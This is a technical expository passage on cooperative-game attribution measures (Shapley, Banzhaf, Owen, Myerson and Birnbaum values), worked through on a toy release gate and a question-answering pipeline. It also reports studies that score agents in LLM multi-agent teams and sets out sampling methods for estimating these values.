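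Straffin derived the Banzhaf value by letting each voter draw a separate probability of saying yes, again with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Leech (1989), in *Power Indices and Probabilistic Voting Assumptions*, showed that the draws need only be independent and have an average of 1/2. A reviewer that is certain to approve half of all changes and certain to reject the rest therefore affects the calculation in the same way as one that tosses a coin each time.

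The average does matter, though. Kling, Kunegis and colleagues (2015) found in *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* that members of the German Pirate Party's online voting platform had an expected approval rate of 0.71. If the gate's voters said yes independently at that rate, H would be decisive in 80% of votes instead of 50%, and each model in 29% instead of 25%.

### One polynomial for both values

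The game theorist Guillermo Owen found a function that contains both values, the *multilinear extension*. Let h, a, b and c be the probabilities that H, A, B and C say yes, and suppose that they vote independently. The probability that the release gate ships a change is then:

f = h(ab + ac + bc − 2abc)

The bracket is the probability that at least two models vote yes. The first three terms count the case of three yes votes three times, so the last term subtracts it twice. Multiplying out the bracket gives the gate's dividends as coefficients, which are 1 for H with each pair of models and −2 for all four voters together.

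The slope of f with respect to h is how fast the probability of shipping rises as H becomes more likely to say yes. It equals the bracket, ab + ac + bc − 2abc, which is also the probability that H is decisive. Because f is linear in h, the slope also equals f when H certainly says yes minus f when H certainly says no. Gelman and colleagues define voting power as this difference. They stress that it is the effect of changing one vote while the others stay the same, and excludes what one could infer from that vote about the others.

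The Banzhaf value is the slope at the midpoint, where every probability is 1/2. For H this is 3/4 − 2/8 = 1/2. The slope for A is h(b + c − 2bc), which is 1/4 at the midpoint.

The Shapley value is the average slope as t runs from 0 to 1, with all the probabilities set to t. This path is the diagonal from everyone saying no to everyone saying yes. Along it, H's slope is 3t² − 2t³, which averages 1/2. A's slope is 2t² − 2t³, which averages 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6.

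Leech gives the general argument. If every other voter independently says yes with probability t, a particular coalition of s of them forms with probability tˢ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹. Averaging this over values of t spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, which is Shapley's weight. Leech adds that this even spread is necessary as well as sufficient, which is true if one distribution has to work for voting bodies of every size. For the four voters in the gate, however, any distribution with the same averages of t, t² and t³ gives the same weights.

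For the pipeline, r, g and c are the probabilities that parts R, G and C are present, and the expected accuracy is f = 0.40g + 0.30rg + 0.10gc − 0.04rgc. Along the diagonal, where all three probabilities equal t, the slope of f with respect to r is 0.30t − 0.04t². This slope is 0.14 at the midpoint and 0.137 on average. At t = 1, when the other parts are certain to be present, it is 0.26, which is the leave-one-out drop for R.

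The two values usually rank voters in the same order, and Napel notes that they always do when the rule can be expressed as weighted votes and a quota. The release gate is such a rule: H has two votes, each model has one, and the quota is four. Napel gives a rare exception with eight voters, in which a proposal must pass two panels. The first panel has four members and needs two yes votes. The second needs three votes, and its chair has two votes while its three other members have one each. The raw Banzhaf value is 0.188 for a member of the first panel and 0.172 for an ordinary member of the second. The Shapley–Shubik index reverses the order, giving them 0.093 and 0.105 respectively.

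The reversal occurs because the panels share the same t. A member of the first panel is decisive when exactly one of the three colleagues votes yes, which is most likely when t is 1/3. At that t, the second panel passes only about a quarter of proposals, so a decisive vote in the first panel often doesn't change the final outcome. Under the fair-coin model, the second panel passes half of all proposals regardless of how the first panel votes.

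### The axioms that single it out

The Banzhaf value satisfies Shapley's axioms of symmetry, null player and additivity, and fails only efficiency. It also satisfies the strong monotonicity that Young used to characterise the Shapley value, because it depends only on a player's marginal contributions.

*Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (Dubey and Shapley, 1979) derives the index for simple games from four conditions, which Napel sets out. Three are symmetry, the null player axiom and the transfer property. The fourth replaces efficiency and requires the values to add up to the total number of swings divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹. For a rule that passes a proposal exactly when all k members of a group say yes, the null player axiom gives everyone else zero, symmetry makes the members' values equal, and the condition on the total sets each value to 1/2ᵏ⁻¹. The transfer property extends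 the result to all other rules. Napel calls the condition on the total artificial, and there seems to be little reason to adopt it unless one has already decided to count swings.

Ehud Lehrer found a more natural replacement in 1988. When two players merge into one that is either wholly present or wholly absent, his rule requires the merged player's value to equal the sum of their separate values. In the pipeline, R and G have values of 0.14 and 0.59, which sum to 0.73. As a single player, they add 0.70 without C and 0.76 with it, for an average of 0.73.

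This is because the scores of coalitions with only one of R and G cancel when their average contributions are added, leaving the average gain from adding both at once. The Shapley value does not have this property. If A and B merge in the release gate, they can ship a change with H's consent alone, and C's vote no longer matters. Their joint Shapley value rises from 1/3 to 1/2, while their joint Banzhaf value stays at 1/2.

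This partly answers the objection by Kumar and colleagues that adding an exact copy of an input changes the Shapley values. In the pipeline without a checker, a second, identical retriever lowered the Shapley total for retrieval from 0.15 to 0.10. The Banzhaf total stays at 0.15, with 0.075 for each retriever. However, G's Banzhaf value rises from 0.55 to 0.625, although the pipeline's answers have not changed. Lehrer's rule also applies only to a pair, so a third identical retriever lowers the Banzhaf total for retrieval to about 0.11.

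### The wider family

A *semivalue* is a weighted average of a player's marginal contributions, with weights that depend only on the size of the coalition and add up to 1. The Shapley and Banzhaf values are both semivalues. So is leave-one-out, which puts all the weight on the coalition of all the other players. Another semivalue puts all the weight on the empty coalition and measures what the player can do alone. Normalised Banzhaf shares are not semivalues, because the divisor changes from game to game.

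| Player | Contribution alone | Banzhaf | Shapley | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever R | 0 | 0.14 | 0.137 | 0.26 |
| Generator G | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.587 | 0.76 |
| Checker C | 0 | 0.04 | 0.037 | 0.06 |
| Approver H | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Each model in the gate | 0 | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0 |

All four columns come from slopes along the diagonal of the multilinear extension. The slope at t = 0 is the contribution alone, the slope at t = 1/2 is the Banzhaf value, and the slope at t = 1 is leave-one-out. The Shapley value is the average slope over all t. Other choices of t give other semivalues, but only the Shapley value always divides the full score exactly.

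The choice of weights matters more as systems grow. With ten players, the Banzhaf value puts almost half of its weight on coalitions of four or five of the other nine, and only 0.2% on the coalition of all nine. The Shapley value puts 20% on coalitions of four or five and 10% on the coalition of all nine. An engineer who wants to know how a part contributes to a complete system would learn little from versions with half the parts missing. However, the Banzhaf value's equal weights can help when the measured scores are noisy.

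### Importance in machines

Reliability engineers use the same slope to decide which part of a machine to focus on. If the parts fail independently, f is the probability that the machine works. A part's *Birnbaum importance*, named after the statistician Z. W. Birnbaum, is the slope of f with respect to the probability that the part works. This slope equals the probability that the machine would work with that part and fail without it. When every part works half the time, the Birnbaum importance equals the Banzhaf value.

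Dubey and Shapley found equivalent theories in fields from sociology to electrical engineering. Rushdi and Rushdi, who note the similarity to Birnbaum's measure, calculate the Banzhaf value with tools from digital circuit design. They write a voting rule as a logical function and take its *Boolean derivative*, a second function that is 1 wherever reversing one voter's vote would reverse the outcome. Counting the ones gives that voter's swings. In the Council of Ministers of 1958, Luxembourg's vote could never matter. Leaving Luxembourg out, France has 5 swings out of a possible 16 and Belgium has 3, although France had twice as many votes as Belgium.

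Birnbaum's measure lets an engineer replace the fair coins with observed rates. Suppose a machine has the same structure as the release gate, with one power supply and three pumps, of which at least two must work. If every part works 90% of the time, the importance is 0.97 for the power supply and 0.16 for each pump. That is a ratio of six to one, compared with two to one for the Banzhaf values of 1/2 and 1/4.

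The same substitution works for a pipeline whose services sometimes time out. If R, G and C are each available 95% of the time and fail independently, R's importance is 0.25, close to its leave-one-out drop of 0.26 and well above its Banzhaf value of 0.14.

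## Choosing the players, the meaning of absence and the outcome

A legislature's rules say what happens when a member votes no. An AI system has no such rule for a missing part, so the analyst has to supply one before calculating a Shapley or Banzhaf value. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, build this choice into the definition of the game. They study teams of agents, which are language models with assigned roles and tools. Each role k has its normal agent aₖ and a reference state bₖ, which is whatever fills the role when aₖ counts as absent. The coalition function is then:

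v(S) = expected score when aₖ fills each role k in S and bₖ fills every other role

The expectation covers both the choice of task and the randomness of the models. The analyst therefore has to choose the players, their reference states, the score and the tasks, and each choice can change which part ranks as most influential.

### Who the players are

A player can be anything that someone might add, remove or change separately. In *Attribution-Based Analysis and Optimization of Modular Agentic Workflows* (2026), the players are upgrades to four components in a workflow. Each upgrade is either applied or not, which gives 16 coalitions. The players in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) are parts of a single prompt.

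The values also depend on which parts the analyst leaves out of the game. Nobody would run the question-answering pipeline without its generator G, so an engineer might treat G as fixed and let only the retriever R and the checker C be players. R's Shapley value then rises from 0.137 to 0.28, the average of 0.30 and 0.26, and C's rises from 0.037 to 0.08. The two new values add up to 0.36, the gain over G alone. They suit someone deciding how much to spend on retrieval, because G no longer gets half of the gain that R and G make together.

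When a system has too many players to study, researchers often take a sample, which can distort the shares of credit. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) tests this on 1,671,587 users of the social network Bluesky. It uses the Aumann–Shapley value, a version of the Shapley value for very many small players, in which every player's participation rises from none to full at the same rate. For one topic, the 10% of users with the most followers received 24% of the credit for the "heat" of the discussion, a measure that combines reach, posts and replies. In panels of 100 users drawn from the most visible 5%, the same tier received 48%. Much of this difference is expected, because such a panel contains a far higher proportion of popular users than the network does. Random panels of 100 also distorted the shares, giving the top 1% of users 0.8% of the credit, compared with 3.7%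 in the full network. The paper also proves that no single rescaling factor can reliably correct the shares unless the measure is linear in the users.

### Groups and communication links

The Shapley value lets players join in any order, as if they had nothing to do with one another. Suppose that reviewers A and B in the release gate run on the same model from the same supplier, so that in practice they are available together or not at all. The *Owen value*, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, handles this by averaging in two stages. The groups join in random order, and the members of each group join one after another, also in random order, before the next group starts. For a player i in a group of g players, with m groups in total, the weight on i's marginal contribution is:

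[ t! (m − t − 1)! / m! ] × [ s! (g − s − 1)! / g! ]

Here t is the number of whole groups that have already joined, and s is the number of members of i's own group that have already joined. With A and B as one group and H and C on their own, H keeps its value of 1/2, while A and B rise from 1/6 to 1/4 each and C falls from 1/6 to 0, as when A and B merged into one player. This is a fair description if A and B join and leave together. If they are only billed together, C can still be decisive whenever they disagree, so its value of 0 is misleading.

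A different restriction applies when players can cooperate only through particular links. The *Myerson value*, also from 1977, starts from a graph of which players can communicate with each other. It splits each coalition into its connected pieces, replaces the coalition's score with the sum of the pieces' scores, and takes the Shapley value of the resulting game. Suppose that A collects the verdicts of B and C and passes them on to H, and that there are no other links. If A is missing, H, B and C are isolated and the change cannot ship, even though the voting rule would allow it, so A becomes a veto player. The Myerson values are 5/12 each for H and A and 1/12 each for B and C. A's share rises from 1/6 to 5/12 solely because of its position in the graph.

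Adding up the values of unconnected groups of agents makes sense for profits but is awkward for accuracy. Two unconnected agents that each answer 60% of questions correctly would have a combined accuracy of 120%. Defining v as the gain over a baseline sometimes avoids such impossible totals, but it still counts a question twice if both agents improve on the baseline for that question.

Lu and colleagues calculate the Owen and Myerson values for their teams of agents. For the Owen value, they put the workers in one group and the orchestrator, an agent that plans the task and directs the others, in another. The orchestrator therefore joins either before all the workers or after all of them. When every agent can talk to every other, all coalitions are connected, so the Myerson value equals the Shapley value.

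### What replaces an absent part

The numbers for the pipeline so far treat an absent part as nothing at all. Now suppose that a small, cheap generator takes over whenever G is absent. It scores 0.30 alone, 0.55 with R, 0.38 with C and 0.60 with both. The scores with G present stay as they were, but the Shapley values change a good deal:

| Player | G replaced by nothing | G replaced by a small generator |
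|---|---|---|
| Retriever R | 0.137 | 0.257 |
| Generator G | 0.587 | 0.132 |
| Checker C | 0.037 | 0.072 |

G drops from first place to second, and the total to be divided shrinks from 0.76 to 0.46, because the pipeline with the small generator already scores 0.30. Both columns are correct, but the left one measures the loss from having no generator and the right one measures the loss from having a worse one. An engineer deciding whether to cancel an expensive subscription needs the second figure.

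The release gate requires a similar decision about silence. If a missing reply from the approver H counts as a no, H's Shapley–Shubik index is 1/2. If silence counts as consent after a day, replacing H's yes with silence never changes the outcome, so H's index is 0 and each model's is 1/3, even though H can still stop a release by saying no. A game with two states per player cannot represent yes, no and silence, so an auditor has to state which two the game compares.

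Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, object that a list of the agents present does not determine v. The same agents can perform differently if they act in another order or if the system routes their messages differently. Each rerun also changes the text that later agents read. Lu and colleagues address the first problem by holding the roles, routing and links fixed, and they average over repeated runs to reduce the effect of randomness. They cannot hold fixed the text that later agents read, so those agents may face inputs unlike any seen in training.

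Jiang and colleagues avoid reruns. They have a language model trace each scored element of the output in one recorded run back to the statements it came from and the agents that produced them. An agent is made absent by deleting its statements from the record. In their example, agent B supplies a key piece of evidence, C rephrases it, and E writes the final answer from B's original. Two more agents write a background fact and a summary that E never uses. B and E are enough to support the answer, so each gets half the credit and the others get none.

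In a medical workflow with three agents, this method used 85.7% fewer model calls than running every coalition, because it needed one run instead of seven. Its attributions had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.81 with those from the full calculation. These results are good for so few calls, but a record of a single run cannot show what would have happened otherwise. If C would have found the same evidence without B, B's half of the credit overstates how much the team depended on B. Jiang and colleagues report cases in which an agent's share of the content differs from the damage caused by its failure, and they do not claim that the traced graph is the only correct one.

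### Coalitions that cannot run

Some coalitions cannot produce any output. An agent team without its orchestrator may have no way to assign work, and the pipeline without G has no answer to check. A common solution, which Lu and colleagues attribute to Xia and colleagues, is to score such coalitions as zero. Lu and colleagues warn that this mixes an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running.

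In the pipeline, G's value fell from 0.587 to 0.132 when a small generator could stand in for it, because much of the larger value was credit for the pipeline's need for some generator. Any required part, even a power cable, would get the same kind of credit. An analyst can use two games to measure this need separately from G's effect on quality. The first gives each coalition 1 if it runs and 0 if it does not, and in the pipeline G gets all of the credit. The second uses a working substitute for G, so that every coalition runs and v measures only quality.

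Zero is also a poor default for some scores. If v is the fraction of answers that contain harmful advice, a system that does not run gets the best possible score. G would then get most of the blame for harmful answers, even when R fetched the text that caused them. If v is running cost, a broken system is the cheapest. In an accuracy game, zero at least matches what a user would experience, since a system that returns nothing answers no questions correctly.

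Another option is to average only over the joining orders in which every stage can run. In the pipeline, G must then join first, which gives 0.40 to G, 0.28 to R and 0.08 to C. The credits still add up to 0.76, but the calculation no longer treats the players symmetrically. G gets credit only for what it can do alone, and none for the gains it makes possible for the others.

### Four ways to intervene on an agent

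Lu and colleagues compared several reference states on the same teams. Their paper exists in two versions, and the later one tests four interventions:

- *Ablation* removes the agent and reruns the team.
- *Introspective removal* leaves the team alone and asks a separate language model, the judge, to estimate how well it would have done without the agent.
- *Model replacement* keeps the role but gives it a different model, here the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B instead of GPT-5.4.
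- *Prompt optimisation* keeps both the role and the model and rewrites the agent's instructions.

The teams had four or five workers and attempted crafting tasks from the game Minecraft (PlanCraft), office tasks such as scheduling and email (WorkBench), research questions over a fixed set of about 100,000 documents (BrowseComp-Plus) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench). Lu and colleagues organised each team in four ways. In the independent topology, the workers do not communicate and the system combines their answers. In the decentralised topology, they exchange findings as equals. In the centralised topology, everything passes through an added orchestrator. The hybrid topology also has an orchestrator but lets the workers talk to one another.

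In the later version, a score is the effect of intervening on an agent, so a positive score under ablation means that removing the agent helps. The earlier version used the more usual convention, in which a positive score means that the agent helps. A reader who compared the two versions without noticing this change would conclude that the orchestrators had gone from the best agents to the worst.

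The change of convention only reverses the sign of the Shapley value. Removing R from a set of parts lowers the outcome by exactly as much as adding R back would raise it, and Shapley's weights are the same for joining s players as for joining all but s of the others. R therefore has a score of −0.137 under ablation. The same is true of the Banzhaf value, but not of a measure based on one coalition. Removing R from the full pipeline lowers the outcome by 0.26, while removing it after G and C leaves the outcome unchanged. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* reports both effects alongside the Shapley value and notes that all three would be equal if the players did not interact.

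Removing an agent lowered success in 91% of the 80 combinations of agent, benchmark and topology, and the few increases were at most 0.017. In every team with an orchestrator, removing the orchestrator lowered success the most, by 0.16 to 0.34. Replacing its model, however, changed success by only −0.04 to +0.03. These teams needed an orchestrator, but GPT-OSS-120B did the job about as well as GPT-5.4.

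Prompt optimisation gave a third set of results. In the teams without an orchestrator, the code-writing worker on LiveCodeBench scored −0.62 and −0.64 under ablation, so those teams could do little without it. Yet rewriting its prompt gained only 0.02 to 0.03. An engineer who uses ablation scores to decide which prompts to improve will often pick the wrong agent. On WorkBench, improving one agent's prompt raised success by 11 percentage points when Lu and colleagues chose the agent by its prompt-optimisation score, and by 4 points when they chose it by its Shapley value under ablation.

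To measure how concentrated the credit was, they turned the absolute scores into shares p₁, …, pₙ and calculated the normalised entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n. This is 1 if all agents have equal shares and 0 if one agent has everything. For Shapley values in the teams with an orchestrator, it was:

| Benchmark | Ablation, centralised | Ablation, hybrid | Replacement, centralised | Replacement, hybrid |
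|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| WorkBench | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

In all eight cases, ablation concentrates the credit on the orchestrator, while replacement spreads it out. The pattern is weaker for leave-one-out scores, where it reverses in the centralised teams on PlanCraft and WorkBench. Entropy also ignores the size of the scores. The median effect of a replacement was only 0.012, so some of the even spread may be noise divided evenly among the agents. Ablation can also concentrate credit on a worker. The independent teams on LiveCodeBench had no orchestrator, but their entropy under ablation was the lowest, at 0.11, because only one worker could write code.

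Replacement scores also depend on the substitute. Lu and colleagues repeated the PlanCraft experiment with five other models as substitutes and found that the rankings changed, especially among agents with low scores. The smallest substitute, Llama-3.2-3B, took almost no useful actions, so replacing an agent with it was much like removing the agent.

### Asking a judge to imagine the removal

Introspective removal is appealing because the judge reads the conversation of a team that has already run, so the team doesn't have to run again. Lu and colleagues tested whether four judge models could predict the scores that coalitions achieved under ablation. They used Spearman's ρ to compare the predicted and actual rankings of the coalitions, and R² to compare the scores themselves. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than guessing the average score for every coalition, and a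 negative number means worse than that.

R² was negative in 50 of the 64 combinations of judge, benchmark and topology. The judges often had the order roughly right but set the scores too high. On WorkBench with independent workers, for example, every judge had a ρ of 0.92 or 0.93, but R² ranged from −2.5 to −5.8. On BrowseComp-Plus with independent workers, the order was also wrong, with ρ between −0.72 and −0.77. The R² values there are below −1,500, which makes the errors look larger than they are. Nearly all the coalitions actually scored close to zero, so any guess well above zero is far worse than guessing the average.

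The judges did well on LiveCodeBench with independent workers, where R² was between 0.79 and 0.96. Half of the coalitions there lacked the coder and scored zero, which was easy to predict. When the agents could communicate, the judges overestimated these coalitions.

A stronger judge did not solve the problem, as GPT-5.4 had a lower R² than the smaller GPT-5-mini in most comparisons. On PlanCraft, Lu and colleagues also tried giving the judge a rubric, letting it revise its estimate, and taking a majority of three estimates, but none of these helped consistently. In the teams with an orchestrator, these variants overestimated the average score by 0.43 to 0.47, when the true averages were 0.11 to 0.15.

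Actually removing agents also gives noisy results, which makes the judges' rank correlations look somewhat better. When Lu and colleagues repeated the ablation runs on PlanCraft, the two sets of results correlated with a ρ of 0.76 to 0.86. GPT-5-mini had a ρ of 0.74 in the centralised teams, so it ordered the coalitions almost as reliably as another experiment would. A judge may therefore be good enough to choose which agents to test first, but its scores can't be used to divide a payment, because the Shapley formula needs the differences between scores and not just their order.

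### Duplicate agents

Leave-one-out ranked the agents much as the Shapley value did in most of these experiments. The mean rank correlation was 0.82 for ablation, 0.70 for introspective removal, 0.63 for replacement and 0.77 for prompt optimisation. Lu and colleagues then intervened on the agents one by one, in the order each ranking gave. Success was 0.004 lower on average with the leave-one-out order, compared with a typical level of 0.38. Because leave-one-out takes much less computation, they recommend it for finding the agents a team depends on most.

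The exception is WorkBench, where the correlation under ablation was 0.50 for independent workers and 0.10 for decentralised ones. It was also low (0.36 and 0.10) when Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with another model. Two of the five WorkBench agents are duplicates with the same tools for customer records and email, so leave-one-out tends to score both near zero, as it did the models in the release gate, while the Shapley value still assigns them credit. Lu and colleagues add that the full team's success levels off in these settings, which makes any worker's contribution hard to see.

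Acting on several leave-one-out scores at once is risky. An engineer can safely delete either duplicate, but deleting both because each scored zero leaves nothing to send the email.

### The same role as veto player and as burden

The reference state has its most striking effect in MetaGPT, a system in which five agents imitate a software company. A Product Manager writes the requirements, an Architect designs the program, a Project Manager divides the work, an Engineer writes the code and a QA Engineer tests it.

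*Agent That Matters*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, calls the Product Manager a "dominant veto player" on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP, and finds that the QA Engineer's effect was negligible or negative. The paper is very probably an earlier version of the study by Lu and colleagues, because the titles are almost the same and both papers find that leave-one-out is a good stand-in for the Shapley value and that introspective removal is a bad stand-in for real removal. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* also cites Lu and colleagues for Banzhaf values, which *Agent That Matters* calculates but their longer paper does not.

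In the earlier version of *Agents that Matter*, Lu and colleagues used model replacement to study MetaGPT on 100 MBPP problems. All five agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the substitute was Qwen3 Coder 30B. The Product Manager scored −0.22 and the Architect +0.16, where a negative score means that the original model did worse than the substitute. When Lu and colleagues replaced the models of the three lowest-scoring agents, the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose from 62% to 79%, and use of the proprietary model fell by 38%.

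One study finds the Product Manager indispensable, and the other finds it a burden. The findings are compatible. In MetaGPT each role works from the previous role's documents, so without a Product Manager the chain may have nothing to start from. We would then expect the role to have a veto, however good or bad its requirements are. The replacement score instead compares two models that both write requirements, and it favours the substitute, which is a specialist in code. A score of −0.22 is therefore a reason to change the model but not to remove the role.

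### The outcome and the tasks

MBPP problems are short, and Lu and colleagues suggest that they may not need elaborate requirements. The Product Manager might score quite differently on a large project. The choice of tasks also affects scores in PlanCraft, which includes some deliberately impossible tasks. Only one worker, the Validator, may declare a task impossible, so its score depends partly on how many such tasks the sample contains.

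Because Shapley and Banzhaf values are additive, an analyst who keeps the results for each kind of task can recalculate the scores for a different mix of tasks without running anything again. The earlier version of the study used 50 WorkBench tasks, with eight from each of five areas, such as calendars and email, and ten that combined areas. A company whose requests are mostly about calendars can give the calendar tasks more weight and recalculate every agent's score.

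The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of tasks. Lu and colleagues audited MDTeamGPT, which simulates a medical consultation. A primary care doctor agent assigns the case to specialist agents, a lead physician agent summarises their discussion, and reviewer agents check the reasoning and the safety of the advice. The audit used 100 diagnostic questions from MedQA and 200 medical ethics questions from MedEthicsQA. As with MetaGPT, the scores in the earlier version compare each agent's original model with a substitute.

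The agents ranked in almost opposite orders on the two sets of questions. Keeping the original model in the Specialist role raised accuracy by 0.016 but lowered the ethics score by 0.06. In the Safety Reviewer role, the original model made little difference to accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.08, more than in any other role. When Lu and colleagues then replaced the models of the Specialist, the triage doctor and the reasoning reviewer, the ethics score rose by 4% and accuracy did not fall. Removing agents instead of replacing their models preserved accuracy but lowered the ethics score.

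The reversal is uncertain. On 100 questions, 0.016 amounts to fewer than two answers, so the agents' accuracy ranking could easily change in another run. The ethics differences are larger and rest on more questions, although a language model graded half of them. The audit gives stronger evidence that measuring accuracy alone would have missed the Safety Reviewer's contribution than that the Specialist helps diagnosis at all.

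Because of additivity, an organisation that cares about both outcomes can also weight the two scores and add them afterwards. With equal weights, the Specialist's combined score is −0.022. Accuracy would need 3.75 times the weight of ethics for the original model's combined score in that role to reach zero.

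## Estimating the values when every coalition costs a run

The release gate's coalition function follows from its voting rule, so an engineer can calculate its Shapley and Banzhaf values by arithmetic alone. When the coalition function is a measured score such as accuracy, the engineer has to run the system on each coalition. Scoring all eight coalitions of the question-answering pipeline on 1,000 questions each takes 8,000 runs. A system with ten parts has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 coalitions and needs about a million runs, and one with 20 parts needs about a billion. Leave-one-out needs only n + 1 coalitions for n parts, or 11,000 runs for ten parts. For Shapley and Banzhaf values, analysts usually score a sample of the coalitions and accept some error.

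### Sampling joining orders

The simplest way to estimate Shapley values is *permutation sampling*, which Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, trace to a 1960 study of the American electoral college by Irwin Mann and Lloyd Shapley:

1. Draw a joining order at random.
2. Add the players to the empty coalition one at a time in that order, and score the system after each addition.
3. Credit each player with the change in score when it joins.
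4. Repeat this for m orders and average each player's credits.

Each order requires at most n new scores and gives one marginal contribution for every player. The estimates add up to the total no matter how few orders the analyst draws.

The *standard error*, the typical size of the random error, is σ/√m for an estimate from m random orders, where σ is the standard deviation of the player's credits across orders, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. The retriever R's credits range from 0 to 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.137. Its value is also 0.137, and an estimate of it from 100 random orders has a standard error of 0.014.

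An analyst who does not know σ can use a worst-case guarantee. If no player ever lowers the score, Hoeffding's inequality implies that sampling ln(2n/δ)/(2ε²) orders puts all n estimates within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten players, an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence require about 1,200 orders and up to 12,000 scores. Only 1,024 coalitions exist, so scoring each one once takes fewer runs and gives exact values. With 20 players, sampling requires about 27,000 scores for the same guarantee, while the exact calculation requires over a million.

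Grouping coalitions by size and sampling from each group, as appliedAI's *Variance Reduced Data Shapley* describes, reduces the error. For R, this removes the variation between joining an empty pipeline, which adds nothing, and joining a complete one, which adds 0.26. With the same number of samples for each size, R's standard error falls by 37%.

Leave-one-out has no sampling error, but it can be further from the Shapley value than a rough sampled estimate. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* tests this on an artificial game in which players interact only in pairs, so the Shapley and Banzhaf values are equal. With 200 samples, the average error was 0.012 for both sampled values. For leave-one-out, the error was 0.17 because it gives both players in a pair full credit for their interaction.

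### Regression and prediction

Permutation sampling uses each score only for the players who join just before or just after it. Regression uses every score for every player. It approximates the coalition function by a sum:

v(S) ≈ β₀ + the sum of βᵢ over the players i in S

KernelSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017 to explain individual predictions, fits this sum to a sample of coalitions. It gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions and requires the sum to match the scores of the empty and full coalitions exactly. If the sample includes every coalition, the coefficients βᵢ are the Shapley values. Fitting the sum to every coalition with equal weights and without requiring exact matches gives the Banzhaf values instead, a result that Wang and Jia credit to Hammer and Holzman (1992).

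An analyst can also score some coalitions and train a predictor to estimate the rest, as *DUPRE* (2025) does for owners of training data. In a test with eight owners and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, Banzhaf values from the best predictor had a correlation of 0.98 with the true ones. The Kendall rank correlation was only 0.70, so about four of the 28 pairs of owners were in the wrong order. Such estimates may be good enough to divide a payment approximately, but not to decide which of two similar owners contributes more.

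### Random outputs add a second error

The scores themselves are also uncertain. An accuracy of p on N questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). Suppose that an engineer tests the pipeline without its checker C on one sample of questions and the full pipeline on another sample of the same size, and finds accuracies of 0.70 and 0.76. The standard error of the difference is:

√[(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.76 × 0.24) / N] = √(0.392 / N)

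With 1,000 questions in each sample, the standard error is 0.02, so the checker's gain of 0.06 is three standard errors from zero. With 100 questions, the standard error is 0.063, which is larger than the gain, so the engineer cannot tell the checker from one that does nothing.

Using the same questions in both runs helps, because a hard question then lowers both scores and the effect cancels. Only the questions on which the two runs differ matter. If the checker corrects a fraction b of all answers and spoils a fraction c, the standard error becomes:

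√[(b + c − (b − c)²) / N]

If the checker corrects ten answers in every hundred and spoils four, the standard error with 1,000 questions is 0.012. A standard error of 0.02 takes about 340 questions instead of 980. With 100 questions it is 0.037, still too large to distinguish the net gain of 0.06 from zero. If the checker instead corrects six answers in every hundred and spoils none, 100 questions give a standard error of 0.024.

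The gain from pairing depends on how random the other parts are. If the generator G writes a new answer in each run, some answers will change between right and wrong for reasons unrelated to the checker, which raises both b and c. The engineer can avoid this by saving G's drafts and giving the checker the same drafts that were scored in the other run.

Averaging over coalitions also reduces this noise. With separate samples of 1,000 questions for each coalition, C's leave-one-out drop is 3.0 times its standard error, its Shapley value 4.8 times and its Banzhaf value 5.4 times. Part of this advantage comes from extra runs, since C's Shapley and Banzhaf values use four scores and the drop uses only two. If the engineer doubles the questions for leave-one-out, the leave-one-out ratio rises to 4.3.

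If the total number of questions is fixed and each order uses fresh questions, it is better to sample many orders with few questions each than a few orders with many. The noise in the scores depends on the total number of questions, but the error from sampling orders falls only with the number of orders. This advice fails when setting up a coalition takes a lot of compute, as when the players are training examples and every coalition requires training a new model.

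### Data Banzhaf and the safety margin

Wang and Jia studied that case, and the claim that the Banzhaf value best preserves rankings under noise comes from their paper. Their players are training examples, and v(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on the examples in S. Most neural networks learn from their data in random order, so the same examples give a different accuracy each time. Wang and Jia estimated the values of 20 CIFAR-10 images, five of them mislabelled, in five runs that differed only in the randomness of training. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for Banzhaf values.

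They explain the difference with a quantity called the *safety margin*. To measure how much better player i is than player j at a given coalition size, they average v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) over all coalitions S of that size that contain neither player. The pair is *τ-distinguishable* if this average is at least τ for every size from 0 to n − 2. The safety margin is the smallest amount of noise that can reverse or tie the ranking of some τ-distinguishable pair. The amount of noise is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in all 2ⁿ scores.

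Wang and Jia prove that the margin is τ for leave-one-out and τ × 2^(n/2 − 1) for the Banzhaf value, and that no other semivalue has a larger margin than Banzhaf. For the Shapley value it is τ(n − 1) divided by the square root of Σ 1/C(n − 2, k), where C(n − 2, k) is the number of coalitions of size k without i and j, and k runs from 0 to n − 2. In units of τ, this gives:

| Players | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
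|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.8 | 16 |
| 20 | 1 | 13 | 512 |

All these margins should, by their definition, be smaller by a factor of √2, because an error of τ/2 in each of two scores is enough to tie two players under leave-one-out. The factor is the same for every semivalue, so it does not affect the comparison.

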